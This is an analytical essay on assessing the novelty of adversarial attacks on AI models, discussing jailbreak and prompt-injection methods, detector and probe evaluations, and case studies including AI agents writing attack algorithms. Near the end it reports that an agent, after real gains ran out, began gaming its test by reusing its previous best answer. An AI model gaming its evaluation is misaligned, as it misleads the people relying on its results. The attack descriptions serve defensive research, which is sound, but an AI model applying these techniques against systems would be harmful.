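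Removing sources from an archive creates controls for attacks in much the same way. A known attack becomes new relative to the archive once every copy of it is gone, regardless of how anyone judges its place in history. Finding every copy is hard. ClaimNov still rejected 18 proposals after their sources were removed, and some of these may have had another close match among the remaining papers.

Invented controls have a different weakness. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) warns that changing the prompt, model or filter used to generate negative examples also changes the false-positive rate. An error rate of 2% on invented attacks therefore applies only to attacks invented in the same way, and the rate for attacks found in the wild could be much higher.

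A sceptic and a defender of the new attack can each nominate historical controls, with reasons, before anyone runs the test. The attacks both accept form the main set. The assessor should also score the disputed ones and report whether including them changes the verdict. If the two sides can't agree that even one past attack was new, they probably disagree about what "new" means, and need to revisit the level of description before computing anything.

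## Testing what the attack does and how it works

Sparse reconstruction compares descriptions of attacks, so it can miss properties that appear only when someone runs them. Experiments can reveal some of what it misses. An assessor can train a defence on the known parts of an attack and check whether it also stops the full attack, run the parts separately and together to see whether they are more effective in combination, and examine the model's internals for signs that two attacks work in the same way.

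### Training a defence on the known parts

If a new attack only combines known techniques, a defence trained on those techniques should have a good chance of stopping it. The assessor can train a defence on examples of the known techniques, leave the new attack out of the training data, and measure how often it gets through. Defences also tend to do worse against altered versions of old attacks, so the assessor should leave some of those out of the training data too and compare how often they get through.

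In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used this design with six ways of jailbreaking a chatbot. They gave each defence one successful example of each method, along with many imitations written by a language model. The best defence, a fine-tuned filter, cut the success rate by 99.6% for fresh attempts with the same methods and by 93.6% for variants it hadn't seen. The variants therefore kept 6.4% of their original success rate, 16 times the 0.4% kept by the familiar versions. Yet some of the variants differed only slightly from the originals, for example by disguising a request with a different code. A defence that searched for patterns of characters also worked well against the familiar versions, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the variants than the filter's did.

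A drop that would be surprising for one defence may therefore be ordinary for another. *AutoRAS* (2026), a method for designing systems of AI agents that resist attacks, scored only slightly lower when stronger versions of known attacks replaced the originals. Its score under attack fell from 82.35 to 81.17 and 81.70 on one set of tasks, and from 88.75 to 86.25 and 85.00 on another. A new attack that lowered this system's score by 20 points would stand out, whereas the same drop might mean little for a pattern filter.

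Stopping the new attack doesn't prove that it is a recombination either. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trained a detector on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth, holding out each family in turn. On average the detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks, with no false alarms. But all four families are designed to make a chatbot reveal its operator's hidden instructions. A detector that learned to recognise this goal could also catch a completely new technique.

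### New to the defence, old to the field

Papers on defences often report tests against "unknown" attacks, but "unknown" may mean only that the training data didn't include them. *MAPE* (2026), a defence for image classifiers, counts FGSM among its unknown attacks, although FGSM dates from 2014 and is the method behind the altered panda.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks that people had written in 2023, then tested it on the following months. In the last month it still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. The detector may have done well because later jailbreaks mostly reused earlier techniques, or because the last month included templates that were also in its training data. Of the roughly 3,900 jailbreaks in the full dataset, 3,000 came from only 76 templates, which the team sampled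 every day according to their popularity.

Another version of the detector retrained itself every week and caught 99.7% of the human-written jailbreaks. Of the machine-written jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, it caught only 14% of those made with GCG and 10% of those made with AutoDAN. Both techniques date from 2023, so the detector's failure to catch an attack doesn't prove that the attack is new.

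A different monitor did much better against the same attacks, catching 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. It tests what a suspicious prompt does, regardless of its wording, by replacing the harmful question with ten others and checking whether the chatbot answers those too. The previous defence had learned how human jailbreaks are worded.

These figures count only jailbreaks that worked. This is good practice because an attack that failed for reasons unrelated to the defence might otherwise be counted as one the defence stopped. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) recommends the same precaution for detectors that read a model's internal activity.

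### A new attack or a weak defence

Some defences don't generalise even between known attacks. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) trained malware detectors against one of two published attacks, PGD and MalGuise, and tested them against the other. Training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training against PGD didn't reliably help against MalGuise.

The choice of defence can even reverse which of two attacks looks newer. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) measured how well image classifiers withstand eight kinds of attack that they were not trained on. The table shows the average over all eight and the results for two individual attacks. The JPEG attack alters an image in its compressed form, and the Kaleidoscope attack covers it with coloured polygons.

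| Classifier | Accuracy, average of eight attacks | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on attacks that limit the change to each pixel | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on attacks that limit the total change | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| DINOv2, a larger model trained on far more images | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% |

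The attack that escapes known defences is Kaleidoscope when tested with the third classifier, but JPEG when tested with DINOv2. Neither result shows which attack came first or which has more new parts.

An earlier version of the paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), suggests varying the strength of the attack as a control. A classifier trained on attacks that limit the total change to an image seemed to resist slightly warped images, but it failed when the warping was stronger. For chatbots, the assessor could vary the number of attempts.

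The other control is to train the same kind of defence on the new attack itself, which shows how much protection is achievable. Kang and colleagues divide a classifier's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy that training on that attack achieves, then multiply by 100. Across six unforeseen attacks, ordinary training scored 14.0 and the best classifier in their main comparison scored 50.7, or about half of the achievable protection.

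For attacks on chatbots, an assessor can adapt this idea by calculating

share of achievable protection = (*s*₀ − *s*₁) / (*s*₀ − *s*₂)

where *s*₀ is the attack's success rate before any training, *s*₁ the rate after training the defence on the known parts, and *s*₂ the rate after training it on the attack itself. The table applies this to Two Halves, the invented attack that divides an instruction between two documents, with invented figures. Paper A planted an instruction in one document, and Paper B divided a request between messages.

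| Attack | What the filter reads | *s*₀ | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out variants of Papers A and B | All documents together | 50% | 7% | 5% | 96% |
| Two Halves | All documents together | 50% | 40% | 5% | 22% |
| Two Halves | One document at a time | 62% | 60% | 58% | 50% |

The 50% share in the bottom row is meaningless because even training on Two Halves itself hardly helps that filter. The filter never sees the whole instruction, so the fault lies in its design. The filter that reads everything together can learn to stop Two Halves, but training on the known parts gives it only 22% of the improvement it needs, compared with 96% for the variants. This is decent evidence that Two Halves depends on something the training examples lacked, and it is the kind of evidence that the independent-fix rule for software flaws requires.

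The missing element may still be an old technique that the assessor forgot to include. To estimate the effect of such an omission, the assessor can remove each known technique from the training data in turn and measure its share. If the shares range from 10% to 60%, then 22% is within the range that a forgotten technique would produce. Repeating the test with two or three different kinds of defence would also show whether the result depends on a weakness specific to one filter.

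### Running the parts alone and together

To test an attack that combines two tricks, the assessor runs the same harmful requests with neither trick, with each one alone, and with both. The assessor should keep the model, its settings and the number of attempts the same, and replace any missing trick with neutral text of the same length so that length doesn't affect the result. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) makes a similar comparison for images, measuring how often adversarial patches succeed alone and with added noise.

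| Prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither trick | 1% |
| A alone | 5% |
| B alone | 10% |
| A and B together | 30% |

To decide whether 30% is more than the parts should achieve, the assessor needs a prediction, and the usual methods disagree.

One method treats the tricks as independent routes to success, so that an attempt fails only if every route fails. A alone fails 95% of the time and B alone 90%. Both figures include the 99% failure rate of the plain request, so we divide by it once to avoid counting it twice:

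1 − (0.95 × 0.90) / 0.99 = 0.136, or about 14%

Another method adds the effects on the scale of log-odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and adding their logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds. A raises the odds from 1/99 to 5/95, a factor of 5.21, and B raises them to 10/90, a factor of 11. Together they should give odds of

(1/99) × 5.21 × 11 = 0.579

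which corresponds to a success rate of 0.579 / 1.579, or about 37%.

The observed 30% is therefore more than twice the prediction from independence but well below the prediction from log-odds. An inventor could use the same four numbers to report that the tricks strengthen each other as a critic could use to report that they interfere with each other.

### Choosing the scale beforehand

The best basis for choosing a scale is how the tricks are thought to work. Independence suits tricks that succeed in separate ways, such as one that obscures what a request means and another that persuades the model to help. Log-odds suit tricks that act on the same tendency. Suppose a model complies whenever its tendency to help, plus random variation, passes a threshold. If each trick raises that tendency by a fixed amount and the variation follows a logistic curve (which looks much like a bell curve), their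 effects add up on the log-odds scale.

A third possibility is that an attack has to pass two filters in a row and each trick helps with a different one. The chances of passing each filter then multiply. If A makes success 5 times as likely and B makes it 10 times as likely, together they should raise the success rate from 1% to 1% × 5 × 10 = 50%.

If nobody knows how the tricks work, the assessor can run a dozen pairs of well-known techniques on the same model and see which scale best predicts their combined success. The new pair then has to exceed the prediction on that scale. A defender who only wants to know how many extra harmful answers to expect could use plain percentages. On that scale, the combination produces 16 more successes per 100 attempts than the 14 predicted by addition (5 + 10 − 1). In each case, the assessor should write down the scale before running the two tricks together.

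Some patterns count as interactions on any of these scales, because no way of adding up the separate effects of A and B can explain them. This happens when A does nothing alone but makes B more effective, or when A helps alone but makes B less effective.

Small samples can also make an interaction appear where there is none, or hide a real one. With 100 attempts, an observed rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 39%, which includes the log-odds prediction of 37%. That prediction is also sensitive to the plain request's tiny success rate. If this rate were 2% instead of 1%, log-odds would predict 22% for the combination, and the observed 30% would be higher than expected instead of lower. Even 5,000 attempts with the plain request would leave the prediction between about 31% and 45%. The prediction from independence changes much less, from 14% to 13% if the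 plain rate is 2%.

### What an interaction says about novelty

If an attack's parts interact, the combination does something the parts don't do separately. European patent examiners also look for this in a combination. But an interaction doesn't show that the combination is new. For example, a disguised request and instructions for reading it may work only when combined, but attackers have combined them for years.

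The lack of an interaction doesn't show that an attack is old, either. B might be a new trick that succeeds 10% of the time whether or not A is present. The experiment starts from a given list of parts, so it can't show whether each part has an earlier source.

A recombination must join its parts in a known way, so the assessor can also test the effect of the joining by keeping A and B the same and changing only how the prompt combines them. Suppose the inventor's arrangement succeeds 30% of the time, while every arrangement in earlier papers succeeds about 14% of the time. The arrangement is then responsible for the improvement, and the claim chart should have a separate row for it. If the earlier arrangements also reach 30%, the inventor's arrangement may be new, but it doesn't improve the success rate.

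### Comparing what happens inside the model

Two attacks can look very different and still exploit the same weakness. Researchers investigate this with probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict, before the model began to answer, whether a jailbreak would succeed. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and recorded the internal activity of five open models at the end of each prompt. When the training data included every method, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

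They then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. On the omitted method, the probes' mean accuracy was typically under 70%, and individual results were often worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better only on a Mistral model whose developers had not tuned it for safety.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of prompts. Their probes, trained on known attacks, failed on many of the ten methods in the experiment, even though all ten were already known. A probe's failure on an attack therefore doesn't show that the attack has a new mechanism. At most, it suggests that the attack works differently from the ones in the training data.

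### Shared weaknesses between models

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) seems to point the other way. They ran 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 open models and checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless text. For each of 10,000 ordinary prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that each model placed closest to it, then calculated how much the two lists overlapped.

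The more similar two models were, the better jailbreaks tended to transfer between them. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, though it was also strong between some dissimilar ones. In three cases, the team then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator became more successful on the original in all three cases, and in one the similarity between the models rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Imitation may change more than the similarity score measures, but the experiment makes it less likely that the correlation is a coincidence.

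Angell and colleagues compare models and attribute jailbreaks to flaws in representations that the models share. This is compatible with Kirch and colleagues' finding that different jailbreak methods have little in common, because that study compares attacks rather than models.

| Attack | Weakness it exploits in model 1 | Weakness it exploits in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | P | P |
| Disguised text | Q | Q |

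In this example, each attack transfers between the models because both models have the same two weaknesses, P and Q. A probe trained to detect P will still fail on disguised text, because disguised text exploits Q.

The table gives one way to reconcile the studies. Another possibility, which Kirch and colleagues acknowledge, is that a universal feature exists but their probes missed it. In either case, transfer between models doesn't show whether an attack is new, because a completely new attack could exploit a weakness that twenty models share.

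### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

Some of the failures may come from small samples. The best method against Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the probe study, succeeded on 14% of the 300 requests, or about 42. If the test for that method contained equal numbers of successes and failures, as the training data did, it had at most 84 prompts. Guessing on 84 prompts would typically score from 39% to 61%, so guessing could easily produce a result slightly below 50%. The median method succeeded 26% of the time on the Mistral model and 2% on Llama 3.2 3B. Mistral's probes were therefore probably trained on many more successful jailbreaks, which may partly explain the exception.

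Accuracy can also make a probe look worse than it is. Suppose a probe gives every failed jailbreak a score of 0.6 and every successful one 0.9, but predicts success for anything above 0.5. It separates the two groups perfectly, yet if they are the same size, it is right only half the time. Measuring how well the probe ranks successful jailbreaks above failed ones avoids this problem.

Even with a ranking measure, a probe may score well because it has learned quirks of its training data sets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to tell attacks from harmless prompts in 18 data sets. When the training and test prompts came from the same data sets, a probe on one model scored 0.996, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. When Fomin tested on data sets left out of training, the overall score fell to 0.912. Across the four main models, the gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.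 Of the most influential features Fomin examined, between 28% and 44% were shortcuts that depended on particular data sets, such as the layout of emails. A probe can therefore fail on an old attack just because the examples come from a data set it wasn't trained on.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found a similar shortcut and a partial remedy. Standard probes had a median ranking score of 0.99 in the usual test, but only 0.87 when they had to distinguish each attacked conversation from an otherwise matching one without the attack. Adding such matched conversations to the training data raised the median back to 0.98, at least for applications the probe had seen in training.

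The probe may also have been applied at the wrong position in the text. For one of Fomin's data sets, accuracy was 43% at the end of the user's message and 65% just before the model's reply. For another, it was 71% and 29% at the same positions. An assessor who tried only one position would have drawn opposite conclusions about the two data sets. The probe's design also matters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) improved considerably on existing designs for detecting requests about cyberattacks, but no single method did best on every kind of unfamiliar data.

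A successful probe doesn't prove a shared mechanism either. In *BASIS* (2026), probes trained on one of six types of prompt injection also recognised the other five, but they only had to detect that an injection was present. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) likewise separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts inside several model families. An unusual prompt may be easy to recognise whatever makes it succeed, so assessors interested in mechanisms should train probes to predict success, as Kirch and colleagues did. The training data should include successful and failed attempts that use the same technique for the same request.

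### Changing the model and checking its ordinary behaviour

Following an attack through the model's layers may reveal more than a probe at one position. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) did this for Llama 2 7B. In the early layers, successful jailbreaks produced activity similar to that of harmless requests, but in deeper layers the activity moved towards that of harmful requests. An assessor could compare the paths of a new attack and an old one. However, the paper's plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, and attacks that follow similar paths may do so for different reasons.

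Changing the model's internal activity is a stronger test because it can show what an attack depends on. Kirch and colleagues used their probes to push this activity towards compliance, which nearly doubled the success rate of harmful requests. Their best probes therefore detected something that affects the model's behaviour, even though these probes often failed on unfamiliar attacks.

To compare two attacks, the assessor can look for a change to the model's internals that stops the old attack, then test the new one with the same change in place. If the change stops both, they may share a mechanism. The assessor also has to test harmless requests and unrelated attacks with the change in place, since a change that makes the model refuse almost everything would stop any two attacks.

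Some questions about mechanism can be answered without access to the model's internals. The verdict on Two Halves depended on whether assistants join fragments from different documents when nobody is attacking them. To test this, the assessor can split a harmless instruction, such as a request for bullet points, between two documents and ask for a summary. If the assistant follows the instruction about as often as it follows the one in the attack, Two Halves is a recombination. If it rarely follows the harmless instruction, the assessor should find what in the attack causes the joining and search for it in the prior art.

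## Three novelty claims judged step by step

Two Halves is an invented attack, so the example could include all the evidence the method needed. With a published attack, the assessor usually has to judge without some of the tests. The three claims judged here date from 2013, 2025 and 2026.

### Adversarial examples in deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made image-recognition networks misclassify photographs by making changes that people could hardly see. They called the altered images "adversarial examples", and many later papers treat their work as the start of research on fooling classifiers. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call that a misconception and trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a filter while keeping the email readable.

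The dispute is easier to settle if we separate the 2013 paper's method, its target and the surprising fact it reports.

For an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, the method looks for the smallest change *r* that makes the classifier *f* give that label:

minimise ‖*r*‖, subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*

An exact solution for a neural network is too hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm.

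A very similar method had appeared a few months earlier, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017). The date is that of a reposted copy, and the paper itself comes from a 2013 conference. Its attacker starts with a malicious file *x*₀ and solves this problem:

minimise *g*(*x*), subject to *d*(*x*, *x*₀) ≤ *D*

Here *g* is the classifier's score, higher for files that look malicious, *d* measures how much the file has changed, and *D* is the most it may change. This is nearly the same problem with the goal and the constraint swapped. Szegedy and colleagues fix the wrong answer and minimise the change. Biggio and colleagues cap the change and make the wrong answer as confident as possible, because a file that only just gets past a detector is easy to stop with a slightly stricter threshold. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly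 follows the slope of the score downwards, and listed L-BFGS as an alternative. On method alone, the December paper is a close variant of known work.

The targets differ more. Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and neural networks with a single hidden layer, using PDF files and handwritten digits. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, one altered digit was obviously a 3 to people, but a support vector machine classified it as a 7. The attacks on neural networks worked well only when the altered files were also made to resemble legitimate ones. Szegedy and colleagues attacked much larger networks, including AlexNet, which recognises objects in photographs.

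Szegedy's team reported that they had to change images very little to change the network's label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to know what networks had learned, and expected that changing the label would take a visible change to the object or its background. For AlexNet, the average change across 64 images was 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The paper also has a good control, which shows that the direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 made the classifiers wrong every time, while random noise many times stronger left the digits hardly readable but still correctly classified in 51% of cases.

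### Was the surprise only hindsight in reverse?

The literature of the time suggests that the result was not obvious in 2013, although it may look that way today because spam filters were already known to be fragile. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study of PDF malware in which the researchers' most aggressive attack against a nonlinear classifier succeeded for 0.025% of malicious files. Those researchers credited the nonlinearity, and the idea that nonlinear classifiers were harder to fool was gaining support. Deep networks are highly nonlinear, so this idea implied that they would be hard to fool too. Biggio and colleagues had already undermined the idea with their own attacks, but they hadn't shown that invisible changes were enough to fool a classifier.

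*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) later linked the two lines of work by arguing that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear classifiers, the kind that early spam filters used. As with the skin drug in the patent example, a later document can show that an earlier attack exploited the same weakness.

Suppose a linear classifier adds up 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. A spammer who changes five inputs by 1 each can shift the score by 5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Someone who changes all 1,000 inputs by 0.005 each, always in the helpful direction, also shifts it by 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.5. People can see five changed words but would not notice a change of 0.005 in every pixel. Both attacks exploit the same weakness, but the imperceptible one only works when there are many inputs and the attacker can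 change them all by tiny amounts. Biggio and Roli don't cite an earlier discovery of this effect, though they would have good reason to.

Szegedy and colleagues' results also suggest that depth matters less than their paper's emphasis on deep networks implies. On handwritten digits, fooling one linear classifier took an average change of 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. More heavily restricted linear classifiers took larger changes to fool, 0.10 and 0.14, but were also less accurate.

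Transfer between models was partly old. Biggio and colleagues had shown that an attacker could train a substitute classifier of the same type on similar data and use it to prepare the attack. Szegedy and colleagues tried networks with different numbers of layers, and networks trained on separate halves of the data. The smallest changes that fooled a network trained on one half fooled the network trained on the other half on only 5.9% of images, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1, they fooled the second network on 43% of images, against 2.7% for noise.

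### The verdict on the 2013 claim

Biggio and Roli both worked on the earlier paper, so they are judging their own priority, but anyone can check the main points by comparing the two methods. Their timeline orders papers by peer-reviewed publication, which puts Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. For judging novelty, the relevant date is December 2013, when their paper was already public.

None of its 13 references concerns attacks on spam filters or malware detectors. That fits Biggio and Roli's description of a "parallel discovery" from different starting points, and it means even the old parts may have been rediscovered independently.

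The 2013 evidence lacks three tests. Running Biggio and colleagues' method on AlexNet would show whether it also finds invisible changes. If it does, the choice of method was incidental. Attacking a linear classifier trained on the same photographs would show how much the result depends on the target model. Testing viewers would show whether people can see the changes, which the researchers judged only by eye.

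We compared this paper with work on evading classifiers that was public before December 2013. Altering an input to fool a classifier was already known, and the search method is a close variant of one published a few months earlier, though large image networks were a new target. We found no earlier report that changes too small to notice could make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer, and experts at the time did not expect it. We therefore class the method as a variant and the finding as new. It was already partly known that an input altered to fool one model can also fool another.

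Defenders and historians will value different parts of this verdict. In 2013, people who protected spam filters learned little, but people who relied on image recognition learned that checking pictures by eye did not protect them.

### Images that change while the answer stays the same

In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the opposite of Szegedy and colleagues by altering photographs so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, while the network kept giving the original label. They claim to introduce a new type of adversarial example and four algorithms for making it, and to show that adversarial examples also exist far from ordinary images.

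Such an image may not count as an attack. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) quotes a common definition, under which an attacker designs the input to cause the model to make a mistake, and warns that "mistake" is hard to define for object recognition. If a picture of a dog turns into coloured noise and the network still labels it "dog", the label fits the original picture but not what anyone can see in the new one. Nie and colleagues compare this to a false alarm. Their example is a face-recognition system that accepts a meaningless image as an authorised user, which its makers would want to prevent.

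Let *J* be the network's error on the correct label *y*. An ordinary attack and the new one then solve these problems:

ordinary: maximise *J*(*x*′, *y*), with *x*′ close to *x*

reversed: minimise *J*(*x*′, *y*), with *x*′ far from *x*

The iterative version of FGSM, the method behind the altered panda, repeatedly adds a small step that increases the error. The main change Nie and colleagues make in the software is to subtract that step instead, repeating this until the image has changed a lot.

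Borji (2022) had published the same definition three years earlier in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, with the same distance requirement and the same reversal of iterative FGSM. This is anticipation by a single source. Searching for an attack by the name its inventors gave it often fails, but it would probably have worked here because the two titles are so alike. The 37 references in Nie and colleagues' paper don't include Borji's, even in a revised version that cites work from 2026. In July 2026, Borji wrote in a second paper with the same title (Borji, 2026) that Nie's team had "independently arrived at essentially the same formulation". Borji is an interested party, but the formulas match.

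| Part of the 2025 claim | Closest earlier source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Large change, same answer | Borji, 2022: same definition | Old |
| Reversed iterative FGSM | Borji, 2022: same reversal | Old |
| A second way of measuring distance, and momentum | Both already in use in ordinary attacks | Recombination |
| Tests on four large image networks | Borji, 2022: two small data sets | New evidence |
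| Images rarely transfer to other networks | Borji, 2022: listed as an open question | New result |
| "Hard to defend" | Borji, 2022: listed as an open question | Untested in the 2025 paper |

With momentum, each step also depends on the previous ones, which helps the search get past small obstacles. Momentum improved the success rate in most of Nie and colleagues' comparisons. But in Borji's follow-up, where all four algorithms had to change an image by the same distance, each succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. The differences reported in 2025 therefore seem to come largely from how much each algorithm changed the image.

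The result on transfer is more useful. In the main comparison, 43.5% to 94.4% of the altered photographs kept their label on the network used to make them, depending on the network and algorithm. On the other three networks, fewer than 4% did in every case. Borji's follow-up found the same pattern with other models and showed that it depends on the data. About 97% of altered handwritten digits kept their label on a second network, compared with 36% of small photographs and 10% of larger ones.

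### Fooling images and excessive invariance

In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported that networks could confidently label images that no person would recognise, which became known as fooling images. Borji reported the same effect in 2022, calling the attack "similar in essence" to fooling images and presenting its use of gradient descent instead of evolutionary search as an improvement. That difference is smaller than it sounds, because the 2015 study had also used gradients for some of its images.

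The remaining difference is that these attacks start from a real picture of the object whose label they preserve, whereas a fooling image can start from anything, including noise. Borji acknowledges that the attack is basically a targeted attack whose target is the correct label. If the same procedure reached the label "dog" just as easily from a picture of a car or from noise, "keeping the original answer" would only be another name for making a fooling image.

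None of the three papers reports that comparison, but Borji's follow-up contains some indirect evidence. On small photographs, a second network still recognised 48.5% of the most heavily altered images, compared with 14.5% when random noise had changed them by the same distance, so some of the original picture had evidently survived. On larger photographs, a model called CLIP recognised only 33% of the altered images but 61% of the noisy ones, so the attack destroyed more of the picture than noise did. The starting picture may therefore matter for small photographs but hardly at all for larger ones.

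Excessive invariance is the broader idea that a model ignores changes that should alter its answer. A simple version follows from linear algebra. Suppose the first step of a network adds two pixel values. Pixels of 3 and 4 give 7, and so do pixels of 7 and 0, so the rest of the network can't distinguish the two images. In general, if the first step multiplies the image by a matrix *W*, any change *r* with *Wr* = 0 has no effect on the output. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) pointed out that someone might alter an image dramatically in this way without affecting the network.

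This suggestion doesn't anticipate the 2025 attack because it doesn't include a working procedure, much like the remark that another ingredient might be "worthwhile to consider". The mechanism may also differ. A change that disappears inside the network leaves its confidence unchanged, while the reversed attack pushes the network towards the label at every step. Excessive invariance also includes cases where one clear object turns into another, such as a readable 3 that becomes a readable 5. The suggestion does make the result less surprising, as does the noise control from 2013, in which classifiers got half of the barely readable digits right.

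### Can a reversal reveal something new?

The reversed procedure only flips a sign and an inequality, but it searches a region that ordinary attacks never visit, because they stay close to the original image by design. Dismissing the idea for making so small a change to the formula would also mean dismissing Szegedy and colleagues' problem, which is roughly an earlier one turned round. Their version asked for the smallest change to an image, and so showed how small that change could be.

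A better test is whether people who knew the earlier work could have predicted the result. They could have predicted the result of the reversed attack in 2025, because fooling images had shown that the region contains images with confident labels, and Borji had already run the reversal. In Boden's terms, allowing large changes is a change of rule, but a superficial one if others have already explored the space it opens.

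The follow-up adds two pieces of evidence that the failure is real and differs from the one found in 2013. Neither earlier paper included a test of its assumption that people would fail to recognise the images. Borji showed small photographs to five people, who recognised 85% of the originals and 8% of the most heavily altered versions, while the network kept its label on all of them. The 8% comes from only 12 judgements, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 25%, which would still leave a very large gap.

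Borji also attacked a network trained to resist ordinary adversarial examples. The network withstood 45% of ordinary attacks but gave every heavily altered image its original label. This is decent evidence that the two attacks need different defences. Borji cites a correlation of about −0.02 between resistance to the two kinds of attack, but this adds little because the new attack succeeded almost every time against every defence in the comparison, so resistance to it hardly varied.

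A fairer test of novelty would be to train a defence on fooling images and check whether it stops the reversed attack. If it does, the two attacks probably exploit the same weakness. Assessors should also run the procedure from unrelated starting pictures, and measure how often equally strong random noise leaves the label assigned by the attacked network unchanged.

We compared the October 2025 paper with Borji's 2022 paper, with fooling images and with earlier remarks about networks that ignore large changes. The 2022 paper contains both the definition and the basic method, so neither is new. The other algorithms are recombinations. The tests on large networks and the finding that the images rarely transfer are new evidence about a known phenomenon. We could not tell whether this phenomenon differs from fooling images only in its starting point. We found no sign that the team knew of the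 2022 paper.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

*Claudini* calls the agents' algorithms "novel" in its abstract but finds no fundamental novelty in its discussion section. The two statements describe the algorithms at different levels. The agents' programs are new as search procedures, because no earlier program matches them in every part and setting, but they belong to a known family of attacks.

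The study is unusually good evidence of how the methods were derived, because the agents saved every version and the researchers traced which came from which. In the run that produced the best-known method, the agent wrote 124 versions, and at least 87 changed only the settings of an earlier one. The winning version combines one published search method with a technique from another. It also adds up errors differently, which the paper treats as equivalent to changing a setting.

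In a second run, against a safety filter, the agent produced 189 versions. It produced roughly the last half after it had run out of real improvements and begun to game the test, for example by starting each attempt from its previous best answer. Counting versions would therefore greatly overstate how much the agents invented.

The routines for escaping dead ends still have the strongest claim to be new, even though one of them has a 2003 source. The two best methods from the runs against the safety filter also contain modifications that the paper calls novel. To judge those, the assessor would need to search the optimisation literature separately, because the agents' library contained only attack methods.

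### What the comparison with tuned methods adds

The researchers compared the agents' methods with 33 older ones on the harmless task of forcing a model to print random strings. They also used standard tuning software to adjust the settings of 25 older methods, with 100 trials for each. The table gives the average error on strings the agents hadn't seen, so lower is better. In the middle columns, the best older method can differ from row to row.

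| Model attacked | Best older method, default settings | Best older method, tuned | Agents' winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

The agents' method has a huge lead on Qwen, a clear one on Llama-3 and almost none on Gemma-7B. It loses on the other two models, and on Gemma-2-2B it loses to the method the agent built on, run at its default settings. Picking the best older method separately for each model favours the older methods, since nobody could have known in advance which to pick.

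Averaging over all five models avoids that problem. The best single older method averages 3.23 at default settings and 2.51 after tuning, and the agents' best methods average 1.85. Tuning the older methods therefore cuts the agents' lead by just over half, from 1.38 to 0.66. This supports the paper's warning about comparisons with untuned methods.

The remaining lead reflects how the comparison was set up as well as the quality of the ideas. The tuning software worked only on Qwen, while the agent developed its methods on Qwen, Llama-2 and Gemma-7B, which should have helped the agent on average. The researchers also removed jailbreak-specific parts from several older methods to compare them as search software, and those methods might do better on the tasks they were designed for. However, the agent needed only about 100 experiments, while the tuning software ran 2,500 trials in total.

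On Qwen, the merged attack did much better than either of its sources. It scored 0.27 (lower is better), compared with 5.24 for the method the agent built on, after tuning, and 2.47 for the older attack that contained the borrowed technique. This suggests that the base method and the borrowed technique interact, but it isn't a full test of interaction because nobody ran the borrowed technique without a base method.

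### Taking the library away

The control closest to removing the alleged sources gave some agents only GCG instead of the full library. With only GCG, the lowest error on the training strings rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 1.06 to 6.03 for GPT-5.5. This supports the verdict of recombination.

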